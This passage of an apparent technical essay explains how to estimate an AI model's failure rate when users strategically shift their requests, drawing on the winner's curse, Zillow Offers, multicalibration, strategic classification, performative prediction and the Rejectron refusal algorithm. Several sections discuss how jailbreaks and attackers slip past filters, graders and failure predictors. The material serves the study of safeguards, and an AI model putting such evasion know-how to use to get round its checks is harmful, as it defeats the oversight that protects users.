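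A fresh sample counters the optimizer's curse only if the developer measures how the chosen option performs on it. This is impossible for many business decisions because the data record only what happened under past decisions. Analysts often use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new ones. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that this practice can lead analysts to report large benefits where none exist, even if they take all the usual precautions.

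They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the remaining 111 papers. Of the 55 that did this, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the improvement, and 35 of these used exactly the same model that had chosen the decisions. The most common defences of the practice were the model's accuracy (25 papers) and its stability across subsamples (19). Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement.

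Bastani and colleagues consider four defences: that the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, that past decisions were random, that the model type is flexible enough to include the truth, and that separate data trained the models for choosing and for evaluating. In one of their counterexamples, a treatment has a dose between 0 and 1, and the outcome improves steadily up to a dose of, say, 0.99 and then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through the origin. Its typical error is only about 6% of the best possible outcome. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the best outcome and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

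A more flexible model would avoid this mistake, so the second counterexample uses one that can represent the truth. Refugees go to one of two cities, and their outcome depends on a personal characteristic *x* but not on the city. Almost all past refugees went to city B, so the data can't easily show whether *x* matters everywhere or only in B. Regularisation, a commonly used penalty on large coefficients that keeps estimates stable, divides the effect evenly between these two possibilities. The resulting model is accurate for past placements because nearly all were in B. But it predicts that people with a low *x* would do better in city A, so an optimiser sends them there and counts a gain that doesn't exist. A second model trained on separate data makes the same error because the penalty pushes it in the same direction.

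Accuracy and calibration are averages over past decisions. An optimiser departs from those decisions by favouring cases where the model predicts unusually good results, and some of those predictions are high because the model is wrong. Bastani and colleagues compare optimisation to an adversarial search for such errors, although nobody intends to exploit them.

The researchers tested the argument in a simulation of refugee placement in the United States. The simulated refugees had realistic ages, nationalities and education, and there were 43 places with limited capacity. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a local effect, with no interaction between the two, so reassigning people could change who found work but not the expected number who did. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to place 1,000 others, and repeated the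 placement 250 times.

The largest false gains came from gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. When evaluated with their own predictions, these models appeared to raise employment by around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that studies of real refugee data had reported. Two other types of model were less biased, but Bastani and colleagues warn against calling them safer, because these models did worse under other simulation settings. Retraining the evaluation model on resampled data reduced the bias for some types of model but not for others.

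None of this proves that the gains in the real studies were false, and one team has since checked its own. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used inverse probability weighting. Here, this method uses only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each by one divided by the chance of that placement. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The estimated gain from better placement was 13.2 percentage points with the predictive model and 14.2 points with weighting. In newer data, the estimates were 8.4 points with the model and 4.3 points with weighting.

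Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original result. The similar estimates support this conclusion, but the 95% confidence intervals of these two weighted estimates both include zero, which weakens the evidence. For the newer data, the interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.7. Some of their other methods gave narrower intervals that exclude zero. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a model's own predictions could have shown that refugee matching works than about whether it does work.

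AI developers are better placed than these analysts because they can run their chosen model on new prompts and look at the answers. They lose this advantage if they rely on an automated grader as a proxy for the real outcome. A developer who picks the defence with the best grades may pick one whose harmful answers the grader tends to miss, and testing it on new prompts with the same grader would not reveal the problem.

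### Who sells a house to an algorithm

From 2018 to 2021, the property website Zillow ran Zillow Offers, a business in which both curses could arise. It made cash offers for homes, based partly on automated valuations, and resold the homes within months. Companies that do this, known as iBuyers, offer owners a quick and certain sale and make money from fees and from the difference between the purchase and resale prices.

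Zillow was already known for the Zestimate, its public estimate of a home's value. In 2021 it reported a median error of about 2% for homes on the market, where the asking price is a strong clue, and about 7% for other homes. The second figure is more relevant to a company that wants to buy homes before their owners list them. Zillow (2021) told investors in an earnings call that November that its home-buying business was supposed to stay within 2 percentage points of break-even.

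A median error of 7% is compatible with such a narrow margin if the errors cancel out over thousands of homes. They stop cancelling out if owners know more than the algorithm. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and every owner knows the home's exact value and accepts any offer above it. Zillow would buy half the homes and overpay by about 8% on average. If only the owners with the most generous tenth of offers accepted, the average overpayment would be about 18%.

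In practice, Zillow converted about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. This doesn't mean the company suffered the full 18%, because owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and some who need to move quickly accept a low offer. The more owners sell for speed, the weaker the link between acceptance and the buyer's mistakes.

Better evidence on this comes from the industry's early years. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. They found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable houses and resold them at a premium of 1.6%, for a total spread of about 5%. People who sold to iBuyers were more likely to leave the area afterwards, which fits the idea that many were in a hurry.

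Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple price model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, using features such as size, age and location. To find out which houses an algorithm can value, they then predicted how large the model's errors would be for each house sold later. iBuyers bought no houses in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, even in places where they were active. Recorded features explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, against 68% in other sales. The remaining variation comes partly from things that an owner knows but a database may not record, such as a noisy neighbour or a bad smell.

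iBuyers avoided hard-to-price houses and earned their lowest returns on the ones they did buy. They may also have avoided these houses out of ordinary caution, because a company may dislike large errors even if they cancel out. But random errors alone would make returns more variable without lowering the average, so the lower returns suggest that owners were accepting offers that were too high.

Buchak and colleagues also fitted a model of the housing market to these data. In the model, when iBuyers could no longer tell good houses from bad ones with the same recorded features, their market share fell from about 5% to just above 1%. An AI developer could similarly withhold a model from the uses where its failures are hardest to predict. That can work well, but the service then covers only the easy cases.

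### Hidden flaws or a wrong forecast

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. It closed the business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce.

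Sellers who knew better than the algorithm may explain at least part of this. Buchak and colleagues give a reason to take this explanation seriously, although their data end in 2018. An iBuyer's main advantage is speed, but by June 2021 homes were selling quickly without one. In about 67% of American metropolitan areas, the typical listed home found a buyer in less than 30 days, compared with 5% of areas a year earlier. When homes sell this fast, owners of good houses have little reason to accept a discount. In Buchak and colleagues' simulation of such a market, the iBuyers' share fell almost to zero, and roughly 80% of the houses they bought after a favourable valuation had hidden problems.

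Zillow's management instead blamed the company's inability to predict how prices would move between buying a home and selling it. In the earnings call, its chief financial officer said the forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices early in the year. Zillow then decided to buy more homes, and price growth slowed. If a forecast for the whole market is 5% too high, every offer is 5% too high, and the company loses money even if sellers have no private knowledge of their homes.

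Zillow's results fit this account well. Its return per home went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Rising prices can explain why the second quarter was so much better than planned, but adverse selection can't, because it only lowers returns. A forecast that was too low by that much could later be too high by just as much. Zillow (2022) reported that its remaining homes were selling faster and at better returns than it had projected, so its forecasts were also wrong for homes that it already owned and could inspect.

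The experience of Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, is harder to interpret. Opendoor (2021) reported that its purchases rose by 79% in the third quarter and that a record share of sellers accepted its offers. Nearly half of the homes it bought were types it had only recently begun to buy. In Buchak and colleagues' simulation, iBuyers do hardly any business in a market that hot. Opendoor's growth suggests either that the simulation exaggerates the effect or that Opendoor's offers, too, had become generous. Buchak and colleagues point to reports that Zillow's rivals bought fewer homes in late 2021, but any retreat by Opendoor came after a quarter of rapid expansion.

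The two explanations also overlap. Owners can see that an offer is high compared with what their neighbours got, even if they know of no hidden problem such as a leaking roof. When a forecast is too optimistic, more owners accept, so the company buys the most homes in the months when its prices are furthest above the market. This is adverse selection over time rather than between houses, and a test of the algorithm on past sales would miss both kinds.

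Zillow could have separated forecast error from selection by tracking the homes whose owners refused its offers. Many of those homes would have sold to someone else within a few months, at a recorded price. A mistaken market forecast makes all offers too high, accepted or not, while sellers' private knowledge makes the accepted offers worse for Zillow than the refused ones. If a tenth of owners accepted, and offers turned out to be 6% too high on the homes Zillow bought and 4% too high on the rest, the average offer was 4.2% too high. Selection then added the other 1.8 points on the homes Zillow bought. Zillow's published totals cover only those homes, so they show only the sum of the two effects.

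## Multicalibration: estimates that hold across many groups

If buyers' estimates were right on average within every group of used cars or houses that sellers could pick out, sellers would gain nothing by choosing which ones to offer. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) formalized this idea as multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with fairness, since a bank's algorithm might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, including the people who would repay. The same method can help estimate how often an AI model will fail once users change what they ask.

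A failure predictor gives each input *x* an estimated probability *p*(*x*) that the model will fail on it. The predictor could be a second language model or a statistical model fitted to graded test results. As before, *f*(*x*) is the true failure probability and E is an average over the test distribution. The outcome *y* of a single attempt is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't.

### Errors that cancel

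A predictor is calibrated if the model fails on 5% of the inputs with a predicted probability of 5%, and likewise for every other predicted value *v*:

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*.

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 5% to 2,000 requests, half of them about medicines and half about household chemicals.

| Requests | Number | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
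| Medicines | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 9% |
| Household chemicals | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1% |
| Both | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% |

The predictor is calibrated because its two errors cancel. If users notice the failures and ask only about medicines, the failure rate rises to 9% while the prediction stays at 5%.

A predictor can even be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs. In the running example, the model fails on 0.1% of the test set overall but on 15% of questions about an obscure file format. A predictor that assigns a 0.1% failure probability to every input is perfectly calibrated on that test set, but its estimate for questions about the file format is 150 times too low.

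Multiaccuracy rules this out for a chosen collection of groups. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 for inputs in a group and 0 for all others. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group in the collection,

|E[*g*(*x*)(*y* − *p*(*x*))]| ≤ *α*,

where *α* is a small tolerance. The predicted and actual numbers of failures then nearly match in each group. Multicalibration also requires a match at each predicted value within each group:

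E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*, *g*(*x*) = 1] ≈ *v* for every *v* and every *g*.

Groups may overlap, so one request can count as a question about medicines, a request in Portuguese and a long prompt.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a simple case to show why multiaccuracy is the weaker property. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of some outcome, a predictor that assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the other half gets the group's average right even though every individual prediction is wrong.

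Errors also cancel in real data. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated how likely the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were to be correct, and corrected these estimates topic by topic. In a small sample of answers about computer security, all with corrected estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct where the model had seriously considered several answers in the reasoning it wrote before answering, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers.

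### Finding a group and correcting it

The basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a list of groups and a set of graded test results:

1. Start with any predictor, for example 50% for every input.
2. In each group, compare the average prediction with the share of inputs on which the model failed.
3. If the difference in a group exceeds *α*, add it to every prediction in that group, and cut off the results at 0 and 1.
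4. Repeat until no group is off by more than *α*.

This produces multiaccuracy, where the tolerance applies to the average within each group. The full algorithm produces multicalibration by dividing each group into slices of inputs with similar predictions and correcting the slices, skipping very small ones.

In the running example, suppose the list contains two groups, all requests and the questions about the file format, and the algorithm starts with a prediction of 0.1% everywhere. This is 14.9 percentage points too low for the file-format questions, so the algorithm raises their prediction to 15%. The average prediction for all requests then rises to about 0.17%, which is too high. If this error exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm lowers every prediction by about 0.07 percentage points. The predictions are then within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth for both the file-format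 questions and all other requests.

Since one correction can partly undo another, it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the average squared distance between *p* and *f*. Suppose a group makes up a share *γ* of the inputs and its predictions are too low by *δ* on average. Adding *δ* to them reduces the squared distance by

*γ*(2*δ* × *δ* − *δ*²) = *γδ*².

The algorithm only makes corrections larger than *α*, so each one reduces the distance by more than *γα*². The distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(*γα*²) corrections, where *γ* is now the share of the smallest group. Estimating the averages from a sample changes the constant but not the argument. In the example, the first correction removes more than 99% of the distance.

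The proof also implies that every correction makes the predictor more accurate overall. With limited data, this can fail because the algorithm starts correcting for chance patterns in the sample. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a trade-off between calibration and overall accuracy and recommends stopping early to control it.

How much data does all this take? For multiaccuracy, the number of graded results grows roughly as

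log(number of groups) / (*α*²*γ*).

Adding more groups therefore requires little extra data. A tester who describes each prompt by 1,000 yes-or-no features and wants a group for every combination of four of them has about 660 billion groups, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 27. By contrast, halving the size of the smallest group doubles the data needed, and halving the tolerance quadruples it.

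Multicalibration needs more data because the slices depend on earlier corrections, which came from the same results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used techniques from data privacy to keep the algorithm from overfitting when it reuses those results. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that for an overall calibration error of *ε*, the data needed by the best possible method grows as 1/*ε*³, compared with 1/*ε*² for ordinary calibration or for a fixed number of groups. By the same error measure, the bound for the 2017 algorithm grows as 1/*ε*⁷. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data with the best method, and 128 times as much under the older bound.

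Checking 660 billion groups one by one would also take too long. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which applies the method to estimates of medical and other treatment effects, describes a shortcut called MCBoost. MCBoost fits a regression to the remaining errors and uses the pattern it finds to correct the predictions. No shortcut works for every collection of groups, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding the groups with errors is in general as hard as a machine learning problem known to be very difficult.

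### Estimates for traffic that was not in the test

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows that a predictor built for fairness also copes with changes in the population. In its example, several hospitals want to use the results of a study done at another hospital. The standard method, propensity scoring, weights each patient in the study by how much more common such patients are at the new hospital, and it requires a new statistical model for each one. The paper proves that a single multiaccurate predictor, built on the original data alone, can do nearly as well at all of them.

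The proof is short when written with the traffic weight *w*(*x*). The failure rate in deployment is E[*wf*], as before, and the average prediction over the deployment traffic is E[*wp*]. The error of the estimate is therefore

E[*wf*] − E[*wp*] = E[*w*(*f* − *p*)].

Suppose *w* is a weighted sum of the groups, *w* = *a*₁*g*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*g*ₘ. Then

E[*w*(*f* − *p*)] = *a*₁E[*g*₁(*f* − *p*)] + … + *a*ₘE[*g*ₘ(*f* − *p*)].

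Multiaccuracy limits each average on the right to *α* in size, so the whole error is at most (|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₘ|) × *α*. If the sum only approximates *w*, with a difference of *r*(*x*), the error grows by at most E|*r*|, because *f* and *p* differ by at most 1.

When questions about the file format grow from 0.5% to 10% of requests, the traffic weight is 0.905 for all requests, plus 19.1 for those questions. Both groups were on the list, so the theorem applies. The multicalibrated predictor assigns a rate of 15% to file format questions and 0.025% to the rest, which gives 10% × 15% + 90% × 0.025%, or 1.52%. This is the correct rate, even though the predictor was fitted only to traffic in which such questions were rare, while the predictor that assigns 0.1% to every request still gives 0.1%.

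The two coefficients add up to 20, so an error in the test can become 20 times as large in deployment. To guarantee an estimate within 0.1 percentage points, *α* must be at most 0.005 points. Because *α* here is a share of all requests, this still allows an error of one percentage point among the file-format questions.

A developer could use such a predictor before release to calculate the failure rate for any mix of requests that seems plausible. After release, the developer could average the predictions over incoming requests, without grading any answers. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the theory from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty.

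Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys. They used the first survey to estimate how many participants in the second had died within 15 years. Mortality was 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second, so using the first survey's rate unadjusted gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning model to 1.1, and the same model with multicalibration to 0.5.

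The multicalibrated estimate was much worse for people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% had died. It was off by 1.8 percentage points, or 79% of the true rate, while propensity scoring was almost exact. Safety failures are often rarer than these deaths, so an error that looks small in percentage points can exceed the failure rate itself.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from online volunteers and artificially exaggerated the difference between the volunteers and the target population. The estimates stayed close even under extreme shifts when they used a form of linear regression to find the remaining errors, but with decision trees the estimates were good only if the shift itself followed a decision tree. This fits the proof, in which the remainder *r* is large when the groups can't represent how the traffic changed. Ye and Li show that repeated corrections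 can combine the original groups into a much richer collection, and that success still depends on how well this collection represents the traffic weight.

### Knowing the predictor's mistakes

A user with inside knowledge might know something about the model's failures that the developer's predictor misses. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study this for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. They measure a predictor's mistakes with a loss, such as the squared error (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is the outcome (0 or 1) and *p* is the predicted probability. If *p* is correct, the average squared error will be *p*(1 − *p*), so every predictor comes with an estimate of its own loss. They ask when someone else can estimate that loss better.

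A line of algebra gives most of the answer. Since *y* is either 0 or 1,

(*y* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*p*)(*y* − *p*).

The left side is the part of the loss that the predictor's own estimate misses. The right side is the predictor's error multiplied by a known factor, so anyone who can forecast one side can forecast the other.

In the theorem, an outsider's advantage is the mean squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) as a loss estimate minus that of the outsider's own estimates. An advantage of *A* implies a multicalibration violation of at least *A*/2 in a group with weights derived from the difference between the two loss estimates. Conversely, anyone who knows a violation of this kind of size *B* can construct loss estimates with an advantage of at least *B*². At *p* = 1/2, the squared error is 1/4 whatever the outcome, so loss estimates can't reveal miscalibration there. This hardly matters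 for safety failures, whose predicted probabilities are usually close to zero.

Gollakota and colleagues checked this on data about credit defaults and bank marketing. They trained several kinds of predictor, then trained other models to estimate the predictors' losses. The advantage grew with the calibration error in the worst subgroup, and there was almost no advantage for predictors that were well calibrated overall. They suggest using loss prediction as an audit, since it needs only standard regression software.

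For chatbots, the theorem applies to the developer's failure predictor, not to the chatbot. A user who knows that the chatbot fails on 15% of questions about the file format has no advantage over a predictor that also estimates 15%, but can still ask those questions and get harmful answers. If the predictor estimates 0.1%, the user has found a violation of multicalibration. The developer could learn about it by paying outsiders to forecast where the predictor is wrong.

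Such an audit works poorly for rare weaknesses because it averages the advantage over the whole test distribution. The user who correctly expects a loss of 0.15 on file-format questions knows that the predictor's estimate of 0.001 is 150 times too low. But these questions make up only 0.5% of the test set, so the advantage comes to about 0.0001. A user with a single working jailbreak would have an advantage far too small for the audit to detect.

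### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is much weaker if the relevant group is missing from the list. Suppose the list instead contains questions about file formats in general, which make up 5% of the test set and include those about the obscure format. The predictor then gives every question in this group the group's average failure rate, about 1.5%. When users ask about the obscure format more often, the predictor estimates an overall failure rate of 0.24%. That is more than double the old rate, so the developer would get some warning, but the true rate is 1.52%.

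A jailbreak invented after the test is harder to account for because, if its wording never occurs in the test distribution, the developer can't reweight any test results to represent it. The predictor will still give it some probability, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this probability is right.

Other groups are on the list but too rare to measure. It takes about 200 graded answers to estimate a failure rate of 15% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample needs about 40,000 inputs to include 200 questions about the obscure file format. A tester who knows what to look for can search a large pool of prompts and grade only the relevant ones, but for a weak spot that makes up a millionth of all traffic, the pool would need 200 million prompts.

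Users may also be able to distinguish inputs that the predictor can't, for example if they have a list of the file-format questions that always cause a failure. If these questions come to make up 10% of traffic, the failure rate is about 10%, but the predictor still assigns each of them a 15% chance of failure and so estimates an overall rate of 1.5%. Gollakota and colleagues describe a similar gap in medicine, where a hospital with a patient's history can improve on a predictor that uses only the X-ray. Adding more groups based on the X-ray wouldn't close this gap. Developers are better placed with prompts, because the prompt contains the wording that makes a question dangerous, and a more powerful predictor might learn to recognise it.

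All of this assumes that the model's behaviour on each input stays the same. If the developer updates the model or its safeguards, *f* changes, and the developer has to grade new answers before trusting the predictor again. Fedorova and colleagues mention online methods, which correct the predictions as graded conversations arrive. Some of these methods work even against an opponent who picks the inputs.

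The assumption can also fail without any change to the model, because whether an answer does harm may depend on how the reader uses it. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock and get the same answer. If the share of burglars among the people asking rises, the average harm per answer rises too, even though the inputs and answers stay the same. A predictor trained on grades for the answers can't detect this, because it estimates only how often the model gives answers of a certain kind. The developer needs other evidence to estimate how much damage those answers do.

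### Experiments with language models

Most multicalibration experiments on language models concern wrong answers. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to hallucinations, which are confident false statements, grouping prompts by topic. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or corrects an earlier claim. On four sets of test questions, this reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

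The researchers also ran a safety experiment on BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B estimated how likely each response was to be unsafe, and the researchers corrected its estimates. Across 4,680 examples, correction with topic groups reduced the mean squared error from 0.166 to 0.107, and adding the reasoning groups reduced it to 0.102. The average calibration error was low in both cases.

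The worst topic matters more under strategic selection, because users who look for failures will choose inputs from it. Its squared calibration error fell from 0.552 to 0.068 with topic groups alone. With the full set of reasoning groups it was 0.106, though the increase could be due to chance. Even 0.068 corresponds to a typical error of about 26 percentage points, although small samples inflate this measure. So the version with the best overall accuracy was not clearly the best choice for a developer who expects users to seek out the worst topic.

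Fedorova and colleagues also corrected a predictor on one set of questions and tested it on another, for all twelve pairings of the four sets. With topic groups alone, the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones in three of the twelve cases. In the worst case, corrections from a set of trivia questions raised the mean squared error on exam questions from 0.233 to 0.432. Adding the reasoning groups helped in every case and left only one where the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones. These failures don't contradict Kim and colleagues' theorem, because the exam and trivia sets contain different questions, and no traffic weight can turn one set into the other.

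None of these experiments estimates how often a chatbot will give harmful answers after its users change what they ask. The BeaverTails experiment comes closest, but it tests how well a model recognises existing unsafe responses, on examples from the same collection. Even ordinary calibration is not yet routine in evaluation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, still call for calibration metrics to become standard in benchmark reports.

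An accurate failure predictor doesn't make the model safer by itself. In the running example, the model fails on 15% of questions about the file format whether the predictor's estimate is 15% or 0.1%. The developer has to act on the estimate, for instance by repairing the model or refusing the inputs with the highest predicted risk.

For refusals, the order of the predictions matters more than their exact values. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. They found that the usual calibration methods, which rescale all scores in the same way, rarely change which inputs rank as the riskiest, so a system that declines a fixed share of inputs would decline nearly the same ones after calibration. Multicalibration can change the order because it adjusts the scores of some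 groups relative to others.

If the developer in the example has the model refuse every question about the file format after the traffic has shifted, the failure rate falls from 1.52% to about 0.02% of requests. But the model then turns away a tenth of its traffic, and it would have handled 85% of those questions safely. The users who wanted the failures will also start looking for another weak spot, and the predictor may not have a group that covers it.

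## Guarantees when an opponent picks every input

Multicalibration covers only the changes in traffic that the developer's list of groups can describe. Other theories assume nothing about the traffic distribution, but they require knowledge of how attackers respond, permission to refuse inputs, or a correct label soon after each decision.

### Filters that anticipate a response

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. An ordinary filter first learns from untampered email. The spammer then changes each message in the cheapest way that gets it through, and the designer responds with a filter built to detect the changed messages.

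The filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in other mail, and adds up the scores. In one version of the game, the spammer could only add words. Each added word subtracted 1 from the spammer's payoff and getting a message through added 20, so the spammer added up to 20 of the most innocent-looking words. In response, the designer worked out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into each incoming message, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam.

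The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer changed them and all 481 afterwards. The new version missed 93. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 of the changed messages and the new one missed 164. No version blocked more than two of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

This recovery depends on complete information. The spammer knows every probability in the filter but assumes that the designer won't react, while the designer knows the spammer's costs and exact procedure. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic. The assumption about the designer's knowledge is more worrying for a defender, because the designer's calculation doesn't account for a spammer with an unexpected trick. Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds, and it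 never settled. The innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped working, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the designer, called Jury, knows less. Jury knows the cost of changing one input into another, but learns the right decisions only from labelled examples. Jury publishes a rule, and then a player called Contestant, who knows the rule and the costs, changes the input if acceptance is worth the cost.

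Their example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Suppose the school wants families with more than 50 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school publishes a cutoff of 50, nearly every family with more than 10 books gets in. If it publishes a cutoff of 90, only families that already have more than 50 will buy enough to reach it. The school then makes the right decisions, but deserving families have to buy books they don't need.

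Hardt and colleagues can compute nearly optimal rules when the cost of switching to an input doesn't depend on the starting point. For general cost functions, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to local optima, meaning rules that no small change would improve.

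Jailbreaks are a difficult case for this approach because rewording a prompt takes very little effort. If users can turn any refused request into an accepted one with less effort than the answer is worth to them, a filter that accepts some requests will end up accepting all of them, so the developer can effectively only accept every request or refuse every request. A useful filter has to make evasion less worthwhile, for example by making it slower or by making the resulting answers worse. The theory also assumes a fixed population of users. They may disguise their requests, but an influx of new attackers would change the average that the guarantee covers.

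### When repeated retraining settles

Most developers don't calculate their opponents' best response. They wait for new data and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this works. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*. Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

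*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

In a simple example, people in one group have a 50% chance of some outcome plus a margin *m*, and people in the other have 50% minus *m*. The model predicts *θ* for this margin, and the prediction changes the margin to, say, 0.2 + 0.2*θ*. Starting from *θ* = 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. But the loss is lowest at 0.33, because a larger *θ* makes the outcomes easier to predict. Retraining finds a model that fits the data its own predictions produce, which may not be the best model to deploy.

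The main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles. Let *ε* be the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Let *β* measure how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

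A service might have two known weak spots and only enough reviewers to check every request at one of them. If attackers can see where the reviewers are, a developer who sends every reviewer to last month's target will catch nobody, because the attackers will have moved to the other weak spot. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which retraining alternates between two values forever.

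*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition on *ε* by considering a random mix of the models deployed over time. The mix approaches stability if the learning method has vanishing regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Moving only a few reviewers at a time is such a method. About half the reviewers end up at each weak spot, where they catch about half the attacks. This arrangement is stable because no fixed division would have caught more of the same attacks, even though half of them succeed. Reaching stability also takes time because, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models a developer must deploy grows as a power of the precision required.

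*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction replaces assumptions about people's aims with assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to changes in the model. The developer therefore needn't know what attackers want or what their attacks cost. But a shared jailbreak makes the response abrupt, because a tiny gap in a filter can attract a large share of the traffic. The 2020 theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but traffic to an unchanged model changes if someone discovers a jailbreak three months after release.

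### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make no assumption about how attackers respond. Their defender may refuse inputs, and decides which to refuse only after seeing them:

1. The defender trains a classifier on *n* labelled examples of ordinary traffic.
2. The attacker, who knows the training data, the classifier and the defender's code, replaces any or all of *n* new ordinary inputs.
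3. The defender sees the resulting batch without labels and chooses which kinds of input to refuse.

With high probability, the defender answers wrongly on at most a share *ε* of the batch, whatever the attacker put in it. The defender would also have refused at most a share *ε* of the original ordinary inputs. Apart from a small extra term,

*ε* = √(2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*),

where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the allowed classification rules are. A linear rule on nine features has *d* = 10.

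The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch. It refuses all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a share *ε* of the batch. The correct rule is always a possible rival, so the algorithm cannot stop while the classifier is still wrong on more than a share *ε* of the batch. It refuses few ordinary inputs, because it never refuses a training example and new ordinary inputs resemble the training examples.

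Suppose requests are harmful if a score falls within an unknown interval. The training examples with scores from 40 to 60 were harmful, and those below 30 or above 70 were harmless. A classifier has to guess about scores between 30 and 40, and an attacker who finds a wrong guess at 35 can send that input a thousand times. Each copy looks unremarkable alone, so a defender who fixed the refusals in advance might answer them all. Rejectron chooses its refusals using the inputs it receives, including the cluster at 35. It finds another interval that fits the training data but gives the opposite answer at 35, so it refuses the cluster.

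The limit on refusals applies only to ordinary traffic. If an attacker fills the batch with unfamiliar inputs, the defender may have to refuse nearly all of it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if no input is more than *k* times as common as in ordinary traffic, the refusal rate is at most *k* times the ordinary rate, which is the same ceiling as for failures under a limited traffic weight. They also warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some people, because the refusals would fall mainly on them.

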